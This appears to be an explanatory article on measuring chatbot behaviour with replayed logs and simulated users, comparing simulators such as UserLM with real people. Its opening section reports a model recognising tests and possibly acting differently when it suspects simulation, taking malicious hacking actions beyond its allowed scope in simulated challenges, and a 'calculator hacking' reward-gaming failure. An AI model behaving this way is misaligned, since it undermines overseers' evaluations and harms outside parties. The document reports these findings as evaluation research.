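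A test of an agent is harder to disguise, because it has to imitate the files and programs that the agent works with. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, with another model simulating the results of most actions. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these replays. The rate was 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found a much higher rate of 41–51% for Astra in scenarios it had invented.

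The replay produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had shown awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. The tests Astra openly recognised therefore don't fully explain its better behaviour, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

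Researchers outside a company can't usually replay its private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. They had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT.

The WildChat estimates were wrong by a factor of about three on average. This is surprisingly good for conversations that were two to three years old, since some kinds of misbehaviour are thousands of times more common than others. Old requests can also expose new failures. The replay revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the right rate, although the models that originally answered WildChat's users did not do this. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents than for the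 others.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, a tool that generates synthetic conversations to test for serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. One possible reason is that a model's everyday conduct predicts its behaviour in more dangerous situations. Another is that Petri's overall scores also mostly reflect everyday failures. Either way, someone who only wants to know which model behaves better may not need logs. Real conversations are more useful for estimating how often each failure happens.

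### Failures that are not in the logs

Even a perfect replay is likely to miss rare disasters. If a failure happens in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a sample of n is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in 10 million. A developer could improve the odds by sampling more of the riskier conversations, but only if the old conversations contain something that triggers the failure.

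Logs of earlier users can't include situations that become possible only when models gain new abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly prohibited it. Astra often suspected that the situation was simulated, so it might behave differently in reality. Still, the invented test let researchers examine a situation they couldn't have found in WildChat's logs.

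Logs have proved useful for recognising familiar attacks and measuring common failures in ordinary chat. But resistance to a new and persistent attacker has to be tested with an attacker that can respond, because a recorded one can't change tactics when a new model refuses. OpenAI runs such tests with attacker models that read each reply and adjust their next message.

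## How do simulated users differ from real ones?

An attacker model is one kind of user simulator, but most simulators play ordinary users. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that recruiting people for every test is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat. A simulator can test a hundred versions of a chatbot overnight, with the same goals each time. The developer also doesn't have to collect anyone's private messages, unless they build the simulator from logs.

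### How a prompted simulator works

The simplest kind of simulated user is a prompted simulator, an ordinary chatbot model instructed to act as a user. The instructions give it a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and often a character and rules of behaviour. The simulator reads the conversation so far and writes the next user message, and the chatbot under test replies. This continues until the simulator writes a stop signal or reaches a limit.

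τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, works this way. Liang Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, describes its instructions: the simulator must reveal information gradually, invent nothing, and stop once it has achieved its goal. It can't decide that it no longer wants the flight.

Researchers can give simulated users detailed characters, such as the fashionable shopper in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) who should use words like "silhouette" and "capsule wardrobe". Liu and colleagues, who found that simulated users gave much more positive feedback than real ones, tried both a plain "human user" and characters suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. They found that GPT models stayed in character better when the labels in the conversation were swapped, so that the chatbot's replies appeared as the user's messages. With this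 change, the simulator still wrote in the assistant's role, and only its instructions told it to be a customer.

### Customer service with people and with simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people. They paid 451 adults in the United States to act out 165 airline and shopping tasks, with three people attempting each. They also ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The same agent, based on GPT-5.2, served both the people and the simulators.

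The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. GPT-4o's messages show some of the differences:

| Share of user messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggesting a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

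In one task, the agent asked for a name and postcode. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, simulating the user, wrote full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person took eight. In another task, the agent found the wrong booking. The person kept repeating that it was wrong, but GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway.

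The people playing customers may account for part of the gap in success. Someone acting out a stranger's order can misread the instructions, whereas a real customer knows what they bought. The researchers discarded badly acted conversations, but small mistakes could remain. τ-bench also defines success crudely, checking only whether the database ends up in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. The gap of up to 14 points is therefore a rough measure of how much simulators inflate an agent's success rate.

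Developers also ask simulators to rate the agent afterwards. GPT-5.1 gave much higher ratings than people did for how human the agent seemed and for willingness to use it again, but slightly lower ratings for whether it had completed the task.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person seems to make some of its habits more realistic and others less so. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the simulator's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

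### Short messages that still look simulated

*AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) found a similar problem in conversational search, where people look for information through a series of questions. Simulated messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for human ones. Better instructions easily reduced the simulated average to 11.0 words, but the share of polite messages rose to 39%, compared with 12% for people.

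The researchers also trained a classifier to tell simulated messages from human ones. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that it rates a random human message as more human than a random simulated one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The AUC was 0.88 with the original instructions and about 0.85 with the best alternative. Showing the simulator examples of short human messages didn't help, as the AUC was then 0.94. Only further training of the simulator's model brought the AUC down to about 0.5.

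The difference affected search results. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran human and simulated messages through the same search method. On the harder of two test sets, the search found nothing relevant for the human message in 86% of turns. In 57% of those turns, it found something relevant for the simulator's message. Telling the simulator to be brief reduced this advantage but didn't remove it. There was no detectable bias on the easier set, so the simulator mainly hid search failures where people struggled most.

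### Comparing whole groups of users

A simulator could match the average length of real users' messages without matching their variety, because some people type two words and others paste in an entire report. Two studies from May 2026 therefore compare distributions, meaning how often each kind of behaviour occurs.

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, covering 16 subjects, in which a user spent at least four turns on one task. Seven simulators then attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot. A language model labelled features such as the type of feedback in each message. If P(c) is the share of real messages in category c and Q(c) is the share of simulated ones, the total variation distance is:

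½ × Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

If 80% of real messages contained no feedback and 20% contained praise, while simulated messages were split evenly between the two, the distance would be half of 30 + 30, or 30 points. This means 30% of the simulated messages would have to change category to match the real ones. The actual distance for feedback was about 45 points for GPT-4o-mini and 27 for GPT-5.2.

Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, compared with 418 for GPT-4o-mini and 659 for GPT-5.2 when each played a plain "human user". When GPT-5.2 was given a character suited to the task, it wrote 2,102 words and disclosed even more about itself, presumably because it worked the character's details into its messages. The requests also differed. Real job applicants mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, such as a CV, while GPT-4o-mini tended to ask how to improve one.

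In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. They then had a language model describe each user's behaviour rather than assign it to fixed categories. The descriptions included how users made requests, reacted to replies, gave background and expressed themselves. Another model turned each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions got similar numbers.

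The researchers then sorted the conversations into 500 clusters using k-means, a standard method that places 500 centres among the data, assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats the last two steps. One cluster might contain conversations in which users give curt orders, and another those in which users thank the chatbot after every answer. To check that the clusters made sense, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

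The final step compares the share of real users in each cluster, P(c), with the share of simulated ones, Q(c). If M(c) is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is:

½ × Σ P(c) log( P(c) / M(c) ) + ½ × Σ Q(c) log( Q(c) / M(c) )

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between real and simulated users' cluster shares is 0 if the shares are identical and log 2, or about 0.69, if the two groups have no clusters in common. A cluster with 4% of real users and 1% of simulated ones adds about 0.005.

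| Users compared with the real ones | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the best prompted simulators differed from real users much more than real users differed from one another. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was fairly good at imitating how users ask for alternatives and reject a proposed solution. But it rarely produced terse, businesslike messages, and it added greetings and thanks that real users left out.

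In both studies, the comparison is weakened because the real and simulated users mostly talked to different chatbots. The users in the logs were mostly reacting to chatbots from 2023 and 2024, while Mehri and colleagues' simulators talked to a much newer one and Liu and colleagues' to GPT-4o-mini. Better replies deserve more thanks and fewer corrections, so some of the simulators' extra politeness may be reasonable. Comparing real users with other real users doesn't fix this, because both groups had the old chatbots. But a better chatbot can't explain why simulators introduce themselves at length or write several times as much as real users.

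### Patience with a bad assistant

*ConvApparel*, a dataset of 4,146 conversations about buying clothes, includes a direct test of patience. Google researchers (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) had 897 paid participants shop with an AI assistant. In about a fifth of the conversations, the assistant was deliberately bad, misreading keywords and dwelling on trivia. Participants then reviewed each conversation and rated how they had felt at each turn. They reported frustration in about 16% of cases with the bad assistant and 6% with the good one.

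According to *ConvApparel*, Google's summary of the study (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant, even though the researchers had told it to quit if it became too annoyed. Simulators that learned from human conversations, through examples in the prompt or through training, reacted more like people, even though those conversations were all with the good assistant. A trained classifier could still tell nearly all simulated conversations from human ones, including those from these simulators.

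### Paid participants are stand-ins too

The people in these experiments weren't necessarily typical users. Meshi and colleagues asked participants to shop as if for themselves, but the participants were at work. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave participants a stranger's problem. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared their simulator with messages written by the organisers of a search competition. Chen argues that such comparisons miss an important difference, because someone whose job is to buy a flight never loses interest in it, as a real customer might.

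Chen therefore used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. The simulator played the customer, a parent seeking a match for their child. At several points in a conversation, it received everything said so far, along with facts such as the child's age and income, and wrote the next message, so it was responding to the same agent reply as the real customer. A language model then classified the simulator's message and the customer's by how close the writer seemed to buying.

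The simulator imitated eventual buyers well but made customers who never paid seem too interested. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. They weighed up the offer in 21.9% of their messages, compared with 40.1% for simulated ones. Someone testing sales tactics on these simulated customers would think pressure works better than it does.

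Chen also told the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or unresponsive. This cut its average error to a fifth, but it still overestimated non-buyers relative to buyers by almost as much as before. Chen concludes that the problem goes deeper than the prompt. But better instructions may have helped more than Chen allows, because even a perfect simulator would show some of this pattern. A customer's next message reflects their actual interest, while the simulator's is based only on the conversation so far. The simulator will therefore tend to overestimate the interest of people about to leave and underestimate that of people about to buy.

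### Why assistants make odd users

Simulated users probably differ from real ones because the language models that play them were trained to be good assistants. Meshi and Goldman find it unsurprising that models trained to be helpful are bad at playing impatient people. Chen adds that assistant training rewards engagement and includes few examples of people who stall or disappear. Fine-tuning can also leave user messages out of the training loss, as in Chang and colleagues' recipe, so the model isn't trained to write them.

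There is little direct evidence for this explanation. In a preliminary test on writing tasks, Mehri and colleagues found that, as expected, the base version of a small Qwen model was closer to real users than the version trained as an assistant. But they tested only one model on one kind of task. The result is also consistent with the finding that more capable models don't reliably make better simulators. For example, they found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was closer to real users than the 70-billion one.

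### Newer simulators argue more

Some recent models are less agreeable as users. Xindi Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, selected WildChat conversations in which the chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed something the user had said. She compared the user's next message with one that a simulator wrote at the same point. A language model judged which messages pushed back by doubting or rejecting what the chatbot had said:

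| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Three of these simulators pushed back more than real users, so we can no longer assume that simulators are too compliant. But Luna pushed back for different reasons than real users did. When the chatbot endorsed the user's view, Luna objected 16% of the time if the view was correct and 58% if it was wrong, compared with 7% and 12% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot partly agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained what was wrong with it.

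This matters when testing whether a chatbot gives in to a stubborn user, because a simulator that objects mainly to errors will rarely push back when the chatbot is right. The Claude results come from only about 200 conversations, and language models did all the labelling, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### When an unrealistic simulator is good enough

A developer who only wants to know which of two chatbots is better may not need realistic simulated users. If a simulator raises every chatbot's score by 10 points, their ranking stays the same.

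In *GAUGE* (2026), a language model judged 25 agents on their conversations with simulated customers. Its ranking agreed closely with an objective check of the agents' success, with a correlation of 0.93 when GPT-5.4 played the customer and 0.94 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. But the correlation was only about 0.51 among the 11 best agents, which matters because developers usually have to choose between agents of similar quality. No real customers took part, so the study can't rule out that the two simulators share the same biases.

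Zerhoudi and colleagues compared their simulator's ranking of 12 search systems with one based on expert judgements. On two of three test sets, about 63 of the 66 pairs of systems were in the same order in both rankings. But the simulator ranked the systems by judging the passages they found, and it did this just as well without a character to play. The result shows that language models can judge search results, but it provides little evidence about whether unrealistic messages are harmless.

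Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested simulators' rankings of agents against real users' reactions. They had six simulators repeat 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like apps and designs. The simulator that best reproduced the users' ranking wasn't the one that behaved most like them, so a developer has to check both ranking and behaviour. When the researchers told a simulator to favour one agent, the agents' ranks shifted, and three existing methods for evaluating simulators didn't detect this. Zhou, Sun and colleagues couldn't test whether simulators reproduce users' rankings, because their participants used only one agent. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

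Mixing simulators can bring them somewhat closer to real users. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the divergence from real users on coding fell to 0.226, from 0.246 for the better simulator alone. On writing, it fell only from 0.466 to 0.459. Adding a less realistic simulator sometimes increased the divergence, and every mixture remained far from real users.

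Simulators can also produce rare situations on request. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had their simulators switch language partway through, pursue a different goal, or approve broken work, and the conversations changed measurably. A developer can therefore test how a chatbot handles a furious customer without waiting for one to appear in the logs. But the attempts to prompt frustration in customer service and shopping suggest that a simulated customer may not show anger the way a real one would. The test also can't measure how often such customers appear.

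## Does training a simulator on logs make it realistic?

If simulated users behave oddly because assistant models play them, a developer could instead train a model on real users' messages. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this with WildChat in *Flipping the Dialogue* and called the model UserLM.

### Swapping the roles

Naous and colleagues reversed ordinary fine-tuning. They made the chatbot's reply the context, so that the model learned to write the user's next message.

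The training data started as 478,498 English conversations. Removing near-duplicates, including 81,196 conversations built on a single template, left 384,336. GPT-4o then summarised what the user wanted in each conversation in general terms, such as recommendations for places to see in Algeria. These summaries make it possible to direct the simulator to a particular task, and they are general because the simulator would only have to copy out a fully detailed one.

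A conversation with K turns gives K + 1 training examples. From a two-turn conversation, the model learns to write the opening message given only the intent. It then learns to write the follow-up given the intent, the opening message and the chatbot's reply. Finally, given the whole conversation, it learns to produce a special marker that means the user has left. The loss is:

−Σ log P(next user message or end marker | intent, conversation so far)

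UserLM's larger version started from the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3. A simulator built on the assistant version did worse. An AI-text detector gave its messages an average 57% likelihood of being human-written, compared with 80% for the simulator built on the base model. This supports the idea that assistant training makes a model worse at playing users.

### Tests against prompted assistants

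UserLM predicted real messages far better than assistants did. On WildChat users it had not been trained on, its perplexity was 4.33, compared with 16.08 for the best assistant tested this way. On PRISM, a collection of conversations from recruited participants, the figures were 7.42 and 20.80.

The other tests looked at what the simulators wrote. All figures are out of 100:

| Test | UserLM | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Real users |
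|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in opening messages | 95 | 74 | 66 | 94 |
| Likelihood of being human, according to the detector | 80 | 3 | 0 | 90 |
| Ending the conversation where the real user did (F1) | 64 | 1 | 15 | – |
| Keeping to the user's role | 94 | 39 | 80 | Not measured |
| Keeping to the original goal | 95 | 71 | 89 | Not measured |

In the role test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it usually gave one. In the goal test, the chatbot couldn't answer and suggested a different subject. GPT-4o accepted the new subject more often than UserLM did.

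The results for ending conversations are convincing because they compare the simulator with what people did. The role and goal tests don't include such a comparison. Some real users would offer a guess or take up an interesting suggestion, so a simulator that never does either isn't necessarily more realistic.

### Why chatbots did worse with UserLM

Naous and colleagues then had simulators present 65 mathematics and programming problems to GPT-4o, ten times each. GPT-4o solved 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM did. They consider the lower figure a more realistic estimate of how well GPT-4o would do with people.

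Most of the drop came from mathematics, where success fell from 85% to 46%. In programming, it fell from 70% to 63%. In mathematics, UserLM gave the chatbot only 76.5% of the pieces of information in the problem on average, while GPT-4o gave 97.1%. Every piece was necessary, so the chatbot often could solve the problem only by luck. Real users leave things out too, but the study didn't measure how often they would with these problems.

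The researchers also restricted UserLM in this experiment because its unfiltered messages weren't good enough. They discarded messages shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, blocked exact repetition, and prevented it from ending the conversation. The 25-word limit was meant to stop UserLM from stating the whole problem at once, and the GPT simulators had no such limit. Some of the difficulty therefore came from these rules rather than from what UserLM had learned from WildChat. UserLM also added its own demands in 44% of conversations, such as a request to name a function "rabbit".

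A simulator can make conversations harder simply by imitating users poorly. In the customer-service experiment by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, agents also did worse with UserLM than with people, which the researchers attribute to its trouble following complicated instructions. UserLM scored 62.0 out of 100 for similarity to people, below the best prompted simulator's 76.0. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. It also gave nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details per message as people did, and used words expressing certainty in 10.6% of messages, compared with 1.0% for people. The test was hard for UserLM because it had been trained to work from a one-sentence intent rather than a page of instructions about a flight.

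### What UserLM still gets wrong in ordinary chat

UserLM did much better when Liu, Yun and colleagues compared seven simulators with users of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Its mix of feedback differed from that of real users by 6.7 points, compared with 25.4 for the closest prompted simulator. It also came closest to real users in what it asked for and how much it revealed about itself. The comparison favours UserLM, though, because some of the test conversations came from WildChat, which UserLM was trained on.

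The trained simulator still wrote too little, averaging 90 words per conversation compared with 150 for real users. The 25-word limit was still in place, which may explain much of this gap. Its vocabulary was also too narrow, scoring 21.4 on a measure of variety, compared with 59.0 for real users. The prompted simulators' vocabulary was too varied, scoring over 110.

UserLM also failed to reproduce differences between topics. Real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, but UserLM's simulated users did not. When it simulated job applicants, it left out the clients and colleagues that real applicants wrote about. A simulator may therefore get the overall proportions roughly right but misrepresent the particular users a developer cares about.

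### Synthetic commenters and real ones

Most of the models UserLM was compared with were assistants given instructions, so these tests don't show whether its training data had to come from real people. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua compared real and synthetic training data as part of Stanford's HumanLM project. They used comments on Reddit posts, so they were trying to simulate commenters rather than chatbot users.

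One simulator was trained on 10,000 synthetic comments and another on about 10,000 real ones, with the same reinforcement learning method. The reward measured how similar in meaning a generated comment was to the one in the data. The reward rose steadily during training on synthetic comments but barely changed with real ones.

The experiment shows that a developer who looked only at synthetic data could think a method was working when it would fail on real people. It doesn't show that real comments produced a better simulator, because each model earned its reward by matching its own kind of data, and Wu and Khatua report no test of the synthetic-trained model on real comments. Measured by that reward, training on real comments hardly worked.

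The likely reason is that synthetic comments are easier to predict. Wu and Khatua measured predictability using the probabilities that Qwen3-8B, which hadn't been trained on either dataset, assigned to the comments in each. Comments by GPT-4o-mini were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own, while real ones were less predictable and much more varied. For example, in reply to a post about whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives, model-written comments gave much the same reasons each time for agreeing or disagreeing, but some real commenters mocked the question, and one objected that ignoring politics is a privilege. Wu and Khatua concede that more varied instructions, or a few real comments as seeds, might improve synthetic data.

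*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator trained to infer things like a person's goal, emotions and position on the issue. It earns a reward when these fit the person's real response. The researchers found that models trained only to imitate responses picked up people's tone but often took the opposite position. Five of the six datasets contain comments, reviews or emails, and the sixth comes from WildChat.

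On the WildChat data, a language model scored how well each simulator captured the main points of the user's real next message. HumanLM scored 6.08 out of 100, the model it started from scored 3.90, and UserLM scored 2.47. HumanLM had an advantage because it had trained on earlier turns of the same conversations. UserLM was also trained on data from WildChat, but it scored lower than HumanLM's starting model, which had no training on users.

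### Is perplexity a good test of realism?

UserLM scores very well on perplexity, which measures how well it predicts users' words, but poorly on a separate measure of how well it reproduces their points. A model can achieve good perplexity by giving reasonable probabilities to many possible next words, without guessing the exact message, so the measure suits conversations where a user might say almost anything. However, when perplexity is measured, the model always receives the real message up to the word it has to predict. In use, it has to continue from its own words, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

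Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, argue that matching a single logged reply is the wrong aim, because the same person could have said many other things. Their method rewards a simulator when a language model cannot easily distinguish its message from the real one. They asked 360 people to read a user's earlier messages and pick the real reply from a pair. On PRISM conversations, people mistook the simulated reply for the real one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator trained only to imitate. On Reddit, the figures were 50% and 41%.

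A result above 50% on this test means that people found the simulated replies more convincing than the real ones, but it doesn't show that the simulated replies were accurate. A simulator could also write a believable message every time and still produce complaints half as often as real users do.

Google researchers tested whether simulators complain at the right moments. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 model on about 130,000 WildChat conversations. Some versions learned only to write the user's messages. Others first wrote a hidden assessment of the chatbot's last reply, including a thought and a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers then gave each simulator real conversations and measured whether it criticised the chatbot where the real user had:

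| Simulator | Perplexity | Criticism at the right moments (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted | 15.26 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained on users' messages | 3.30 | 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained with hidden assessments | 3.11 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | Not measured | 79.0 |

Training cut perplexity to about a fifth but hardly changed the timing of criticism, and the version with the lowest perplexity had the worst timing. Gemini, which wasn't trained on logs, did best. Its score may be too high, because Gemini also labelled the real users' reactions and judged the simulated ones. But that can't explain why the trained versions of Gemma improved so little on the prompted one. At 4 billion parameters, training helped much more, raising the score from 57.3 to 72.1 without the assessments and to 69.3 with them.

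Perplexity is therefore useful for checking whether a simulator has learned the language of a particular group of users, but it doesn't show that the simulator reacts as they would.

### Training a chatbot against a simulator

A simulator with obvious faults may still be useful for training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small chatbot by reinforcement learning, each with a different simulated user. Two other models scored the conversations to supply the reward. One simulator was a model fine-tuned to imitate WildChat's users, and the others were the same model instructed to act as a user.

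The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, with two of the chatbots answering side by side. People preferred the chatbot trained with the WildChat simulator to the original 58.1% of the time. They preferred the chatbot trained with a prompted simulator to the original only 50.6% of the time, so training with that simulator had made no detectable difference. When people compared the two trained chatbots directly, they preferred the one trained with the WildChat simulator 57.3% of the time.

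This is the best evidence that logs make simulators more useful, because real people judged the result and only the simulator differed. But the advantage is modest, and the study with people covered only writing. On WildBench, the largest gains were also in creative writing, role-play and editing, with no clear difference in mathematics or coding. The chatbot had only 3 billion parameters, so a stronger one might gain less.

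Larger simulators trained on WildChat had lower perplexity and produced better chatbots. The chatbot beat the original in 75.0% of WildBench comparisons with a 32-billion-parameter simulator, up from 67.9% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Using a larger prompted simulator did not significantly improve the chatbot. Perplexity therefore seems a reasonable guide for comparing simulators of different sizes trained in the same way on the same log.

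### Each log produces different users

Suh and colleagues trained only on data from WildChat's users. Suh and Chang could compare logs because they had used UserLM's method to train a simulator on each of their seven datasets for the perplexity tests.

Pairs of simulators received the same goals, taken from a third dataset, and talked to the same chatbot. A classifier given only the simulated users' messages identified which simulator had written them 63–92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a classifier trained only on the original datasets was right 59–75% of the time. The simulators had evidently learned patterns specific to their training data, which persisted even when their goals were the same.

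These habits affected the chatbots' results. Each simulator brought 100 mathematics problems to two chatbots, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, five times each:

| Simulator's training data | Qwen solved | Llama solved | Qwen's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 9.6% | 10.0% | −0.4 |
| WildChat-4.8M | 16.2% | 13.8% | 2.4 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 18.2% | 17.6% | 0.6 |
| Arena | 13.0% | 12.4% | 0.6 |
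| ShareChat | 26.8% | 22.0% | 4.8 |
| ShareGPT | 24.8% | 14.4% | 10.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 12.6% | 9.8% | 2.8 |

Qwen's success on the same problems ranged from 9.6% to 26.8%, depending on the simulator. A developer would judge the two chatbots equally good with the WildChat simulator, but Qwen clearly better with the ShareGPT simulator. On programming problems, Qwen's lead ranged from 3.2 to 11.4 points.

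No people attempted these problems, so nobody knows which simulator's score was the most realistic. The WildChat simulator's score is no more likely to be realistic just because it was the lowest. The simulators had to keep their messages between 3 and 25 words, as UserLM did, which may partly explain the low scores. But every simulator followed the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain the differences between them.

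To measure how much a simulator loses when it has to predict another dataset's users, Suh and Chang define a transfer gap. NLL(A→B) is the logarithm of perplexity when a simulator trained on dataset A predicts users in dataset B. The gap between A and B is:

½ × [ NLL(A→B) − NLL(B→B) + NLL(B→A) − NLL(A→A) ]

Subtracting NLL(B→B) adjusts for some datasets being easier to predict than others. For example, the WildChat simulator has a perplexity of 6.02 on ShareGPT, compared with 5.62 for ShareGPT's own simulator. The ShareGPT simulator has a perplexity of 6.65 on WildChat, compared with 6.41 for WildChat's own. The differences between the logarithms are 0.069 and 0.037, and their average, the transfer gap, is about 0.053. This means that using the simulator trained on the other dataset raises perplexity by about 5% on average.

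Across all 21 pairs of datasets, the transfer gap tended to be larger when a classifier could tell the two datasets apart more easily. The correlation was 0.86 for simulators based on Qwen and 0.80 for those based on Llama. A developer can therefore train a classifier, which takes little compute, to estimate roughly how well a simulator will transfer before training it. But the classifier distinguished WildChat from ShareGPT more easily than LMSYS-Chat-1M from Arena (86.2% compared with 77.4%), even though the transfer gap between LMSYS-Chat-1M and Arena is about twice as large. A small gap doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either, since Qwen solved more than twice as many mathematics problems with the ShareGPT simulator as with the WildChat one.

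The classifier can also help choose training data when a developer wants to imitate the users of one service but has to train on conversations from others. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to estimate the probability s that a conversation came from the target dataset, then picked conversations from the other six in proportion to s / (1 − s). A conversation with an 80% probability was 16 times as likely to be picked as one with a 20% probability. Training on this selection always gave lower perplexity on the target than training on the same number of conversations picked at random. For three of the seven targets, it also beat a random selection twice as large.

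This method still needs some real conversations from the target service, because the classifier has to learn what the service's users are like. Training on WildChat makes a simulator more like WildChat's users, and the study with people suggests that such a simulator can help a chatbot with other users too. But to know how a chatbot will do with their own customers, developers need logs from those customers, or at least a test with some of them.

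## What can logs show about people that user studies cannot?

Developers build simulators to imitate users, but many researchers want to understand the users. Zhao and the rest of the WildChat team expected real conversations to help with this too. Researchers could already study people by methods such as questioning them or watching them in a laboratory, so logs are worth using only if researchers can learn something from them that these methods miss.

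Logs can show behaviour that few people could describe accurately. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and that requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

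### Four ways to study users

Surveys and interviews rely on what people say about themselves. In a laboratory study, researchers watch participants do tasks. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to groups by chance, for example one that can use a chatbot and one that can't. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is probably the cause.

| Method | Is the behaviour natural? | Can researchers follow one person? | Do they learn intentions and outcomes? | Can they identify causes? |
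|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Mostly | Yes with accounts, poorly with IP addresses | Only what users write | Rarely |
| Surveys and interviews | They get only people's own accounts of it | Yes, if people keep answering | Yes, if people know and admit them | Rarely |
| Laboratory study | Less so, as people know they are being watched | Usually only for a session or two | They can ask, and check the work | Only with random assignment |
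| Randomised experiment | It depends on the setting | For as long as it runs | Only if they measure them | Yes |

Researchers can also combine these methods. Cursor's A/B tests, for instance, were randomised experiments that used logs to measure the results.

### Do people change how they use a chatbot?

Logs should be especially useful for following people over months, which is expensive in a laboratory. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson used them to study whether people change how they use chatbots with practice.

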